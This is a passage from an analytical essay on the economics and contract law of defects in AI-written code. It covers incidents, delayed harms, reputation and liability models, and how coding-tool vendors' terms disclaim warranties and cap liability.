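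If Amazon is right, these outages aren't evidence about AI-written code, though bad advice from an AI agent may still have cost it sales. But Amazon sells an AI coding tool, Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to play down the role of AI. After an earlier outage that involved Kiro, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and pointed out that users decide which actions Kiro may take (The Decoder, 2026). Lovable had given a similar answer, but in this case the user was Amazon itself. Employers that don't sell coding tools may have a motive to exaggerate the role of AI, because blaming the tool can be less embarrassing than blaming their own testing.

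### Faults in open-source projects

When AI-written code fails in open-source projects, users and maintainers bear the consequences. For example, the crash bug that Devin wrote in Firecrawl lasted 42 days, and would have taken up the time of anyone who ran into it and whoever repaired it.

Security holes create work for users as well as maintainers. Claude Code wrote the faulty code in MyTube that let a stranger become an administrator. After the maintainers published a fix, everyone who ran the program had to install it or remain exposed. The time from the faulty commit to the fix therefore understates how long some users are at risk. Users of free software also have no purchase price to reclaim, and they may not know that an AI tool wrote any of it.

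### Costs that no incident report records

Employers bear much of the damage as paid working hours, which accounts of losses seldom include. After the March outages, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset", which required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Michels and colleagues also cite data from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers. Completed tasks rose by 34%, but bugs rose by 54%, incidents per proposed change more than tripled, and review time rose more than fivefold. Review time may include waiting, so it doesn't directly measure paid hours. The data also don't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

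Some of the cost will come later. Michels and colleagues describe a study by the vendor GitClear of 153 million lines of code changes from 2021 to 2024. Refactoring, or tidying existing code without changing what it does, fell from 25% of changes to below 10%, while duplicated code rose about fourfold. A future programmer may have to make the same correction in every copy, which Optus failed to do on its subdomain. But the study covers code in general, so it can't show that AI tools caused the shift.

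These hours are not an externality when the employer pays for both the tool and the repairs. The employer can then compare the costs with the benefits and cancel the subscription, so market discipline has a better chance here than with leaked data, but only if the employer notices the cost. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, which Michels and colleagues also discuss, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They were 19% slower with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may be out of date, but people can still misjudge costs they bear themselves.

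Volunteer maintainers have less control, because they review code from tools they didn't choose, and nobody pays them for the extra hours. The Rust programming language project has banned vibe-coded contributions, and the Linux kernel requires a label on AI-assisted ones. The data-transfer program curl used to pay people who found security holes, but its creator, Daniel Stenberg, closed this bug bounty after a flood of poor AI-written reports. Maintainers had to check those reports, just as they have to check AI-written code.

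Maintainers may also lose the rewards that keep them working. Michels and colleagues summarize an economic model by Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann in which maintainers' rewards are bug reports, help with documentation and public recognition. AI tools make it cheaper to build on open-source packages, so more people use them. But someone who never reads the AI-written code, or even learns which packages it uses, is unlikely to report a bug or thank anyone. In the model, the loss to maintainers outweighs the gains from cheaper software, leaving society worse off. This result depends on how much maintainers care about such rewards, and the problem should matter less for projects with salaried maintainers.

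People whose data leaks can do even less. In February 2026, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no row-level security on its database. About 4.75 million records were exposed, along with 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Moltbook's creator had said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it.

The security firm Red Access reports 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, so many of these exposures may not involve faulty code. Red Access found them while investigating employees who use AI tools without permission. An employer can therefore lose data through a tool it never chose and whose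 subscription it can't cancel.

Someone whose data leaks may never find out. Palmer complained that Lovable had not notified the affected users. Even a person who hears of the leak will struggle to prove what harm it caused them. If a criminal uses their phone number two years later, the number could have come from any of a dozen leaks.

### Whom companies hold accountable

In a 2026 survey of 213 IT leaders by CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, 46% said that the chief technology officer or the vice-president of engineering is ultimately accountable for AI-related failures. Only 12% had a dedicated governance function. Although 81% had seen more production problems that they attributed to AI-generated code, 92% were confident that such code was ready for production.

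The 46% figure is mildly encouraging for market discipline, because those executives can usually decide which coding tools their company buys. An executive who takes the blame for a tool's failures has a personal reason to choose a better one. But the company still pays for the failure unless its contract lets it recover the money from the vendor. If a defect takes four years to surface, the executive who chose the tool may have left by then.

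### Why the best-known cases surfaced quickly

A failure is more likely to become famous as an AI failure if it surfaces while people still remember which tool wrote the code. Enrichlead's founder had just boasted about using Cursor, and Moonwell's code carried Claude's name. Defects in code from the same period that take longer to surface can't have become famous yet.

The famous cases may also make repayment look more common than it is. Moonwell could calculate each borrower's loss from public transaction records, and it published its repayment plan within four days. Few companies could do that for a leak that had gone unnoticed for years. The cases in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long defects usually stay hidden or how often victims are repaid. The table leaves out Amazon's outages because nobody has confirmed that AI-written code caused them.

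| Case | Link to an AI tool | Delay | Main cost-bearers | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | Claude co-wrote the change, but may not have made the error | Probably about five days before launch, then four minutes | Borrowers and Moonwell | Moonwell proposed $2.68 million |
| Lovable apps, 2025 | Lovable built the apps | Unknown; Linkable was still open 65 days after discovery | People in the databases; app owners with exposed keys | None reported |
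| Lovable app with student accounts, 2026 | Lovable built the app | Unknown | Students and other users | None reported |
| Enrichlead | The founder said Cursor wrote all the code | Within 48 hours of the founder's announcement | Founder and customers | None reported |
| Firecrawl | Devin wrote the faulty change | 42 days to the fix | Affected users and whoever repaired it | None reported |

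## Why would delay, and costs that fall on others, weaken market discipline?

No published account of the failures above mentions a payment by a tool vendor. Vendors could still have enough reason to prevent defects, because even a small chance of a large penalty can outweigh the cost of prevention. A vendor that cares only about money will prevent a defect if:

cost of prevention < harm × chance of attribution × internalised share ÷ (1 + r)^t

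The right-hand side is the penalty the vendor expects. The internalised share here is the part of the harm that the vendor pays once someone has traced the defect to its tool. The delay in years is t, and r is the vendor's discount rate, the yearly return it wants on its money. At a rate of 15%, a $115 bill due next year is equivalent to a $100 bill due today.

All the figures in this example are invented. A defect will do $100 million of harm, and preventing it would cost the vendor $1.5 million. There is a 10% chance that someone traces the defect to the tool, in which case the vendor pays 20% of the harm. If the harm happens at once, the expected penalty is $100 million × 0.1 × 0.2, or $2.0 million, so the vendor saves money by preventing the defect. If the harm happens after three years, the present value of that penalty falls to about $1.3 million, and the vendor is better off leaving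 the defect in. Prevention stops being worthwhile for the vendor at a delay of just over two years. In both cases, prevention would be well worth $1.5 million to society.

| Case | Chance of attribution | Share | Delay | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for everything at once | 1 | 1 | None | $100 million |
| Delay only | 1 | 1 | 3 years | $66 million |
| Low share only | 1 | 0.2 | None | $20 million |
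| Weak attribution only | 0.1 | 1 | None | $10 million |
| Weak attribution and low share | 0.1 | 0.2 | None | $2.0 million |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 years | $1.3 million |

Delay alone cuts the penalty by a third, while weak attribution and a low share together cut it by a factor of 50. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the delay would have to be 28 years to have the same effect. Delay changes the decision in this example only because the other two factors have already brought the penalty close to the cost of prevention. Halving the delay would raise the final penalty from $1.3 million to $1.6 million, but doubling the chance of attribution would raise it to $2.6 million.

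### Delay also destroys evidence

The longer a defect stays hidden, the harder it usually is to trace, but the formula treats delay and attribution as separate. Programmers rewrite the lines around the defect, companies delete old logs, and the people who remember which tool they used change jobs. Suppose the chance of attribution starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. After three years it is about 5%, and the expected penalty is roughly $670,000, half of what it would be with discounting alone. For the vendor, this loss of evidence has the same effect as raising its discount rate from 15% to about 44%.

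Time can occasionally help investigators trace a defect to its source. If the same odd mistake appears in dozens of programs, they may notice that all of them came from one tool, which no single incident would have revealed.

### Reputation as a bond

The invented share of 20% could be much too low, because a scandal can cost a vendor more in lost sales than the harm that caused it. Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep sellers honest, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that no court enforces any promise and that managers place no value on honesty. In their model, buyers can't see quality before they buy, but if a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next purchase and never buy from that seller again.

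Even then, sellers cheat if the price only just covers their costs, because they lose no profit when customers leave. To keep sellers honest, buyers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". A seller delivers good quality if future premiums are worth more to it than the one-time gain from cheating. Competing sellers spend the premium on things that are worthless without their reputation, such as advertising, and they forfeit that investment, like a bond, if they cheat.

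For a big vendor, the bond could be very large. Suppose a coding tool earns its vendor $60 million a year above costs (another invented figure). At a discount rate of 15%, that income is worth $400 million if it lasts forever. A vendor that would lose all of it should spend $1.5 million on prevention even if the chance of getting caught were only 0.4%, or 0.6% with a three-year delay. But Klein and Leffler assume that every customer leaves. If only 2% did, the vendor would lose $8 million, and with a 10% chance of attribution the expected loss would be $800,000, which is less than the cost of prevention.

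Hahn and Layne-Farrar argue in *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, which Microsoft partly funded, that the market for ordinary software does respond to security problems. In 2002, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months so that about 8,500 people could work on security, at an estimated cost of at least $200 million in lost productivity. Hahn and Layne-Farrar presume that software makers do this because they expect it to pay in the long run. However, people know that Microsoft makes Windows, whereas when an app written by an AI agent leaks data, the headlines name the app rather than the company behind the agent.

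Klein and Leffler's theory depends on buyers knowing who made the product. If they don't, bad quality hurts the whole industry's sales rather than those of the firm responsible, and every firm lets its quality slip. The theory also works better for goods that people buy often. Many customers pay for coding tools monthly, but a customer whose code has a hole that surfaces after four years will have renewed 48 times before learning about it.

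*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) includes this delay in a similar theory. In the basic version, the markup on a good product has to equal r times the extra cost of making it good rather than barely acceptable. If buyers take longer to discover the quality, or are less likely to discover it at all, the effect is the same as raising r, so the markup has to be larger.

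Suppose a careful coding tool costs $10 a month more to run than a careless one, and r is 15% a year. If buyers always discover the quality after a year, the vendor needs a markup of $1.50 a month to stay careful. If they take three years, the vendor needs $5.21. If they have only a 10% chance of discovering it in any given year, the vendor needs $15. As in the penalty formula, the small chance of discovery has a larger effect than the delay.

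Buyers also need a way to tell that they are paying for care. Rasmusen criticizes Klein and Leffler's theory for assuming that buyers know each firm's production costs. Klein and Leffler do say that buyers who are unsure can treat conspicuous spending, such as expensive advertising, as a sign that a firm has a lot to lose. But a coding tool might cost more because it is more careful or just because it runs a bigger AI model, and buyers would struggle to tell which.

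### Can the lesson reach the next model?

By the time a defect surfaces, the vendor may have retired the AI model that wrote it. Klein and Leffler show why an end date can stop reputation from disciplining a seller. A seller about to close has no future sales to lose, so it cheats in its last period. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay a premium in that period. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

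But a company that retires a model usually sells the next one under the same brand. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm with many products has more reason to keep each of them good, provided that customers who get a bad one buy less of everything the firm sells. Market discipline can still work after a model is retired if buyers treat its failures as evidence about the new one.

If tests show that a vendor's new model no longer makes a mistake its old one made, a sensible buyer will ignore the old failure, and the vendor escapes the penalty for it. The faster models improve, the easier it is for a vendor to say that the problem has been fixed. But some weaknesses are common to many models. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested almost never supplied security rules that the request had left out, whichever company's model they used. A failure of that kind in a retired model is still a reason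 to worry about its successor.

A vendor can also learn from an old model's failure without being penalized for it, by turning the failure into a test for its next model, perhaps quite cheaply. But it has to hear about the failure first. If it releases a model every year and the defect takes four years to surface, it will have released several more models with the same weakness by then.

A vendor and its customers can sometimes learn about slow defects from early ones. If 100 security holes have the same cause and surface at a steady rate over five years, the 20 that surface in the first year are enough to alert them to the other 80. Delay weakens market discipline most when nearly every defect of a given kind surfaces late, or when the early cases look unrelated.

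### What buyers and sellers don't know

Reputation can discipline a seller only if buyers eventually learn about quality. MacLeod surveys research on how people enforce incomplete contracts and finds that repeat purchase works much better for some goods than for others. Security seems to be one of the goods for which it works poorly.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, apply the lemons argument about used cars to software security. Suppose a careful coding tool costs $40 a month to supply and a careless one costs $20. Buyers would pay $50 for a tool they knew was careful and $25 for one they knew was careless. If half the tools are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will offer at most $37.50. That doesn't cover the cost of the careful tool, so it disappears, even though buyers value it at $10 more than it costs to supply.

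Hahn and Layne-Farrar point out that software differs from used cars, because every copy of a program is the same. The lemons argument can therefore apply only between programs, and a single good review can inform every buyer. Coding tools fall between the two cases, because all of a vendor's customers may use the same AI model but each gets different code. Customers can learn from a benchmark how often the model makes a certain mistake, but not whether it made that mistake in their code.

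The buyer of a bad used car soon finds out. Economists distinguish goods by when buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they have to drink. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not know even after using them. Repairs are a typical case, because customers may still wonder after paying whether they needed the work or even received it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) extends this concern to computer experts.

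Customers can easily judge a coding tool's speed by using it, but its security is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Insecure code that has never been attacked looks the same as secure code. A customer whose software is never attacked may be satisfied with a tool that writes dangerous code and renew it for years.

Sellers may know as little as buyers. Anderson and Moore concede that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is, and Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the lemons argument for this reason. In a lemons market the seller knows the quality and the buyer doesn't, whereas in Grigg's view neither side knows enough about security to make a rational decision. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), Grigg admits that the evidence for ignorant sellers is anecdotal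 and suggests testing whether suppliers' claims correlate with the number of security incidents.

The remedy depends on who is right. A seller who knows that its product is good can offer a guarantee cheaply, and buyers can take the guarantee as a sign of quality. A seller who doesn't know how good its product is can't tell what the guarantee will cost. Forcing sellers to disclose what they know won't help much either if they know very little.

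Vendors of coding tools, however, could run thousands of hidden security tests, much as Wu and colleagues did, to estimate how often their tool makes each kind of mistake. They couldn't tell from these tests which customers' programs contain a hole, but the average rate is what they would need to improve the tool or price a guarantee. If a vendor hasn't measured that rate, the expected penalty may be too small to make measuring worthwhile. Grigg's objection is therefore weaker for coding tools than for security products whose performance is very hard to test.

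### Vendors that cannot pay

Liability could make up for some of what buyers don't know, but a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court might award. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, notes that economist Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and safety standards rests on two weaknesses of liability: the firm may go bankrupt, and its victims may not sue.

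Suppose that the vendor in the first example is a start-up with $10 million, and that the law makes it pay for all the harm whenever someone traces a defect to its tool. It would owe $100 million, but it can lose only $10 million. With a 10% chance that the defect is traced, its expected penalty is $1 million. Preventing the defect for $1.5 million would therefore cost the vendor more than it saves, even with no delay and even if the damages were raised to $200 million.

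Delay makes it less likely that a vendor can pay for a defect, since a start-up may have closed before the defect surfaces. The largest vendors could afford to pay for most single defects, but perhaps not for a flaw that their tool wrote into thousands of customers' programs. Safety standards have an advantage here because a regulator can enforce them while the vendor is still in business.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

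A low share for the vendor isn't necessarily a mistake. Anderson and Moore write that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the cheapest cost avoider. For many defects in AI-written code, that party may be the deployer. It knows whether the code will run a weekend game or a hospital's records, and who should have access to which data. It can order a review, keep sensitive data out of the program and fix security holes later. The vendor often knows none of this and has no access to the code once it is in use.

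If vendors had to pay for every loss from defects, they would have to charge for risks they can't see. Hobbyists would then pay higher prices to cover banks' mistakes, or vendors would refuse risky customers. Deployers would also have less reason to check the code if vendors covered all their losses. If deployers bear the losses instead, they can decide how much safety they need and pay more for a tool that provides it. That would give vendors a reason to build safer tools even without liability.

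The cheapest cost avoider depends on the defect. If a deployer can catch a missing access rule with a $20,000 review, and the vendor would have to spend millions to make its model infer such rules, the deployer should do the review. But suppose the model keeps using a dangerous parser, like the one in Wu and colleagues' test, and the vendor could train it to stop for $1.5 million. If 1,000 deployers each paid for a $20,000 review to catch that mistake, they would spend $20 million. The vendor could then prevent the mistake for much less than the deployers combined, although any single deployer could fix its own code for less than the vendor would spend.

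The argument for leaving the risk with deployers also assumes that they are competent and that they bear the losses themselves. Many of Lovable's customers had no technical training and couldn't have judged a database rule. Deployers may care too little about harm to other people. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might well pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else. A deployer may likewise pay to protect its own business but not its users' privacy.

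Lam's analysis supports sharing the risk. In the model, a software vendor can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding bugs before hackers do, and expert users can protect themselves once they hear of a bug. A vendor that is liable for all the damage still ignores what users' precautions cost them, so it spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on finding bugs later. Partial liability combined with a minimum security standard can lead everyone in the model to spend the right amount. The model has a single vendor, ignores prices and assumes that courts can see what everyone spent on security, so it is better evidence against full liability than for any particular share.

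Lam also finds that vendors are more likely to release insecure software if they can fix it later. The vendor of an AI coding tool may be under even less pressure to prevent security flaws, because the deployer usually has to fix the delivered code.

### Why deployers may check too little

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) examine how much firms will check the work of AI agents. In their theory, a firm hands a task to an agent if the agent is cheaper than a person, and has an expert verify the result only if that costs less than the firm's verification budget for the task. If it costs more, the firm may use the work unverified. One of their examples is a codebase that passes every functional test but contains a vulnerability deep in the software it depends on.

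Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of verifying work equals the expert's wage times the feedback latency (the time faults take to surface), divided by the expert's experience. Under this assumption, work whose faults take four years to surface costs the same expert four times as much to verify as work whose faults take one year. They argue that the expert remains responsible for the work until its faults would have surfaced, even if the checking itself was quick.

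The assumption that checking costs more when defects take longer to surface fits an insurer who guarantees the code better than a colleague who approves it and moves on. An experienced reviewer might spot a missing access check in ten minutes, whether the hole would otherwise have surfaced in a month or in four years. The theory allows for this only in part, by letting experience reduce the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues also consider cheap checking by AI, but they assume that the checking AI shares many of the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

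The main version of their theory takes the verification budget as given. An extension lets the firm choose it, and here the priced liability wedge comes in: the degree to which the harm from unverified work costs the firm money. The firm picks the budget that minimizes the sum of what it spends on checking and what it expects to pay for the harm that gets through. With invented figures, in millions of dollars, the choice might look like this:

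| Checking | Cost of checking | Harm that gets through | Firm's total if it pays for all harm | If it pays for 20% | If it pays for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Light | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

For the same code and the same cost of checking it, a firm that pays for all the harm from defects checks thoroughly, one that pays for 20% checks lightly, and one that pays for 2% doesn't check at all.

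Catalini and colleagues derive the general version of this result. The firm's best budget rises with the liability wedge and the number of agents it uses, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. They also derive that a bigger budget leads to more verified work, though this follows almost directly from their definitions. They argue, without deriving it, that weak liability creates a lemons market in which cheap unchecked work drives out careful work. They only sketch the extensions and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

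It is not surprising that firms check less when they pay for less of the harm, and this result doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption about latency. But it applies to the firm that uses the agents. That firm's losses discipline a tool vendor only if they reach the vendor through lost sales or a legal claim, so the vendor's share of the harm may be much smaller.

The theory may understate the effect of delay in one respect. In its equations, delay makes verification more expensive but doesn't change the liability wedge. If evidence fades and companies close while a defect stays hidden, the wedge shrinks too. Firms would then have the least reason to check for the defects that are most expensive to check for, such as one that surfaces after four years.

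## What do coding-tool vendors promise, and what do they disclaim?

The contract between a vendor and a customer largely determines how much of the customer's loss the vendor has to pay. Vendors of AI coding tools promise very little in these contracts about the code their tools write. They typically let the customer own the code, leave the customer to check it, and refuse to guarantee that it works or is secure. Some make one generous promise to business customers, to defend them against claims that the tool's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights.

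### Ownership comes with responsibility

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 legal documents from nine providers of coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Cursor and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses into four groups: who owns the inputs and outputs, who is responsible and liable, what the provider may do with the data, and how the terms treat automated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users own the output under ownership, and users' accompanying duty to evaluate that output under responsibility.

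All nine providers paired rights with responsibility in this way. The rights let a customer change or sell the code, but owning a program with a hidden security hole doesn't give the customer a claim against the vendor whose tool created the hole.

Treude also found that the terms treat an agent's work as the customer's own use of the tool, however autonomously the agent acted. Newer terms make this explicit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what the company's agents do and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. Their one-sentence clause on code generation warns only that other people's licenses may apply to the code. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, customers who let the tool run its own code without review assume all the risks.

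Customers can realistically meet the duty to check when a tool completes one line at a time, but it is much harder when an agent changes forty files overnight. The customer may have bought the agent to avoid reading them all. Treude adds that developers rarely see these duties inside the product and instead encounter them once, in a long legal text, when they open an account.

The sample doesn't cover the whole market, and one of the documents, a service agreement for Amazon's CodeWhisperer, dates from 2023. But a buyer would have struggled to find a vendor among these nine that took responsibility for the code its tool produced.

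Consumers get similar terms from general chat services, which many people also use to write code. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Microsoft's Copilot set for consumers in the EU. Two people checked each service's terms against a list of 59 questions, and a third settled disagreements. None of the six providers promised anything about quality or accuracy, even to paying customers. All six made users liable for the outputs and accepted no such liability themselves.

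Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't carry this responsibility because they have little control over the output. The provider trains the model, adds its own hidden instructions to the user's request and can change the service without notice. If an answer is bad, the user can only reword the request and try again. The researchers therefore consider the terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, though a court might not agree.

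They also argue that providers must either be unable to deliver good quality or be trying to escape their obligations. They leave out a more innocent explanation, which is that a provider may be unable to promise that one chatbot will suit every use, from recipes to payroll software. That would explain why the provider makes no general promise, but it could still make a narrower one, such as that the tool won't write database commands that let an attacker insert their own.

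### One contract, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses rather than consumers, show how the parts of such a contract fit together. Suppose a phone company bought a coding agent on these terms and the agent broke an access check, as in the imagined version of the Optus breach.

The phone company owns the code, and clause D.3 makes the company responsible for judging whether the code is fit for use, including whether a person should review it first. If the company deployed the code after its tests passed, Anthropic could cite this clause to argue that the company should have checked the code more carefully.

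Clause L.1 contains the warranties, which are promises a party can be sued for breaking. Anthropic gives two, neither of them about code. It warrants that it is authorized to enter into the contract and that doing so doesn't violate its own corporate rules.

In clause L.2, Anthropic provides its services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. It also disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to many sales unless the contract excludes them, such as that goods are of ordinary quality or fit the buyer's known purpose. Anthropic made no promise about the access check, so the phone company can't easily argue that Anthropic broke one.

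The company might argue instead that Anthropic was negligent, but the limits in clause L.3 apply to negligence and product liability as well as to breach of contract. The clause excludes some kinds of loss entirely, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, along with any "consequential" damages. These are roughly the indirect losses from a fault, such as the business a company loses after a security breach makes the news. The clause caps liability for any other loss at the amount the customer paid in "the previous 12 months".

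The same limits apply to Anthropic's claims against the customer. But they benefit Anthropic more, because the customer nearly always suffers the large loss when an agent writes a security hole.

Clause K contains the indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain kinds of claims. If an outsider sues the phone company for copyright infringement in the agent's code, Anthropic will, with some exceptions, defend the case and pay the judgment, and the cap doesn't apply. The promise doesn't cover patent infringement claims. It also doesn't cover lawsuits by customers whose passport numbers were leaked by the agent's code, so the phone company would have to defend itself against those.

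The phone company's own indemnity to Anthropic is fairly narrow. It covers claims about the data the company put in or about uses that Anthropic forbids, but not every claim about a defect. If the people whose records leaked sued Anthropic directly, Anthropic would probably have to pay for its own defense.

Finally, clause J bars class actions and requires binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Hearings are usually closed, so even a customer's win might do little to warn other buyers, which weakens the reputational pressure on the vendor.

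### How other vendors' terms differ

OpenAI promises slightly more. In its business agreement of May 2025, it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That would help a customer if the documentation described a security feature that didn't work. It wouldn't help much if the agent wrote a bad access check, unless the documentation had promised good ones. OpenAI also lifts its liability cap in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct, an exception Anthropic's terms don't contain.

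In return, the customer must give OpenAI a broader indemnity, against outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications or content. The section on content deals with outputs as well as inputs. Suppose a clinic uses OpenAI's tool to write an app, the app leaks medical records, and the patients sue OpenAI. The clinic might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The cap on what OpenAI owes the clinic for a defect doesn't limit what the clinic owes under this indemnity.

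In its April 2026 terms for individual Copilot users, GitHub declines to guarantee that the output is free of "errors, vulnerabilities, or intellectual property claims", and it tells users to review, test and validate everything before use. Users must also cover GitHub against claims that arise from Copilot's code in their products. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic similarly disclaims any warranty of security, and it requires consumers who build a product with Claude to cover Anthropic against losses related to that product.

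Cursor, now named Grok Build, made similar changes. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that in June 2025 Cursor added a warning about errors in its suggestions and put all the risks of using them on users. The table also draws on the terms that Treude and Pandit and colleagues studied.

| Vendor and date of terms | Customers | What it promises about the code | Who covers whom when outsiders sue |
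|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 and November 2026 | Businesses | The service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims about its apps and content |
| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Individuals | No guarantee against errors or vulnerabilities | The user covers GitHub |
| Cursor, June 2025 and January 2026 | Users under the standard terms | Nothing; users bear the risks of its suggestions | The user covers Cursor for unauthorized use, broken laws, violated rights and submitted content |
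| Google Gemini, November 2025 | Consumers | No assurance of accuracy or performance | The user is liable for outputs |
| Replit, August 2025 | Users under the standard terms | Code may be "erroneous or incomplete" | The user covers Replit for losses from their use |

Who indemnifies whom matters most for people outside the contract. Someone whose data leaks never agreed to a cap or a disclaimer, so those clauses generally can't stop them from suing the vendor. But if the customer has to repay the vendor's losses, even a successful lawsuit may cost the vendor little. The indemnity protects the vendor only if the customer can pay. A hobbyist who promised to cover GitHub's losses couldn't pay for a serious breach, so GitHub would still bear most of the cost.

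Anysphere, the vendor of Cursor, asks more of its suppliers than it offers its users. Under Cursor's *Inbound Master Services Agreement*, a supplier may have to correct and redeliver work that Anysphere rejects, at no extra charge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a contractor building to order knows what the buyer wants, while the vendor of a widely used tool doesn't. The supplier's duty also begins when Anysphere rejects the work, so it might not cover a defect that passed inspection.

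### What a cap does to a late claim

Suppose a business pays $60,000 a year for a coding tool, and a security hole in code the tool wrote leads to a breach that costs the business $4 million. If the vendor's liability is capped at twelve months of fees, the business can recover at most 1.5% of its loss. If the breach costs $40 million, it can recover at most 0.15%. Under the contract, the vendor owes that customer nothing for losses beyond $60,000, so the cap gives the vendor no more reason to prevent a catastrophic hole than a moderately expensive one.

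Delay can shrink the cap further. Say the business subscribed from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, and the tool wrote the security hole at the beginning of January 2027. An attacker finds it on 1 July 2029, and the business makes its claim on 1 March 2030. The cap depends on when the twelve months end.

| Twelve months counted back from | Fees paid in that time | Share of the $4 million loss |
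|---|---|---|
| The writing of the hole, January 2027 | $60,000 | 1.5% |
| The breach, July 2029 | $30,000 | 0.75% |
| The claim, March 2030 | $0 | 0% |

A cap of zero is only one reading of these contracts. OpenAI counts back from "the event giving rise to liability", which could mean either when the vulnerable code was written or when the breach happened. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a site that tracks changes to such contracts, also gives a cap of twelve months' payments for the later version of OpenAI's terms. Anthropic refers to the previous 12 months without specifying the date they are counted from. The customer would argue for an earlier date, and an arbitrator might be reluctant to accept a reading that leaves a former customer with nothing.

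Anthropic's consumer terms are clearer. They cap its liability at what the customer paid in the six months before the damages first arose, or $100 if that is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 while subscribed, and $100 if they had cancelled more than six months before that date.

The claim may also fail before the cap matters. The business has to show that the vendor owes it something, and the disclaimer removes the simplest argument, that the vendor broke a promise about quality. If $3 million of the $4 million were lost sales, the exclusions would prevent the business from recovering that part, whatever the cap was. Laws can override some of these clauses, especially for consumers, but a business that signed standard terms shouldn't rely on that.

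Vendors can also limit how long customers have to sue. According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), Cursor replaced arbitration with lawsuits in Texas courts from 13 August 2026, and added time limits, including one year for federal claims. If the year starts when the tool writes the code, the limit would bar claims over the typical security hole, which lasted more than a year in the studies of human-written code. The limit would be a much smaller obstacle if the year started when the customer discovered the breach. Other buyers would at least learn more from public court cases than from closed arbitration.

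Liability caps protect a vendor less well when its tool repeats the same flaw for many customers. If one mistake hurt 10,000 businesses that each paid $60,000 a year, their caps would total $600 million, enough to worry even a large vendor. But each business would need a valid claim and, under terms like Anthropic's, would have to bring it alone. For most businesses with small subscriptions, a claim would cost more than it could recover.

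### Why promise to cover copyright but not security?

Vendors have sensible reasons to disclaim defects. They have little control over how customers use the code, and they could be liable for losses far larger than what the customer paid. To cover those losses, they would have to raise prices. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without the limits on its liability.

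The argument about price depends on how often the tool causes serious losses. If one in 1,000 customers a year had a $4 million breach because of the tool, covering those losses would cost an average of $4,000 per customer. A vendor that charges $60,000 could absorb that or raise its price by about 7%. If the rate were one in 50, coverage would cost $80,000 per customer, which is more than the fee. Nobody has published the real rate. The vendor's risk is also greater than these averages suggest, because one flaw could hit hundreds of customers in the same month.

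Copyright indemnities are a useful test of these reasons, because they involve many of the same problems. The vendor doesn't control how a customer uses the code, a copyright owner may notice the copying years later, and the damages could far exceed the fees. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both cover such claims for business customers with no cap. They use exceptions to deal with their lack of control. Anthropic won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, or from the customer changing the output or combining it with other technology. OpenAI excludes customers who ignored or disabled its filtering, citation or safety features.

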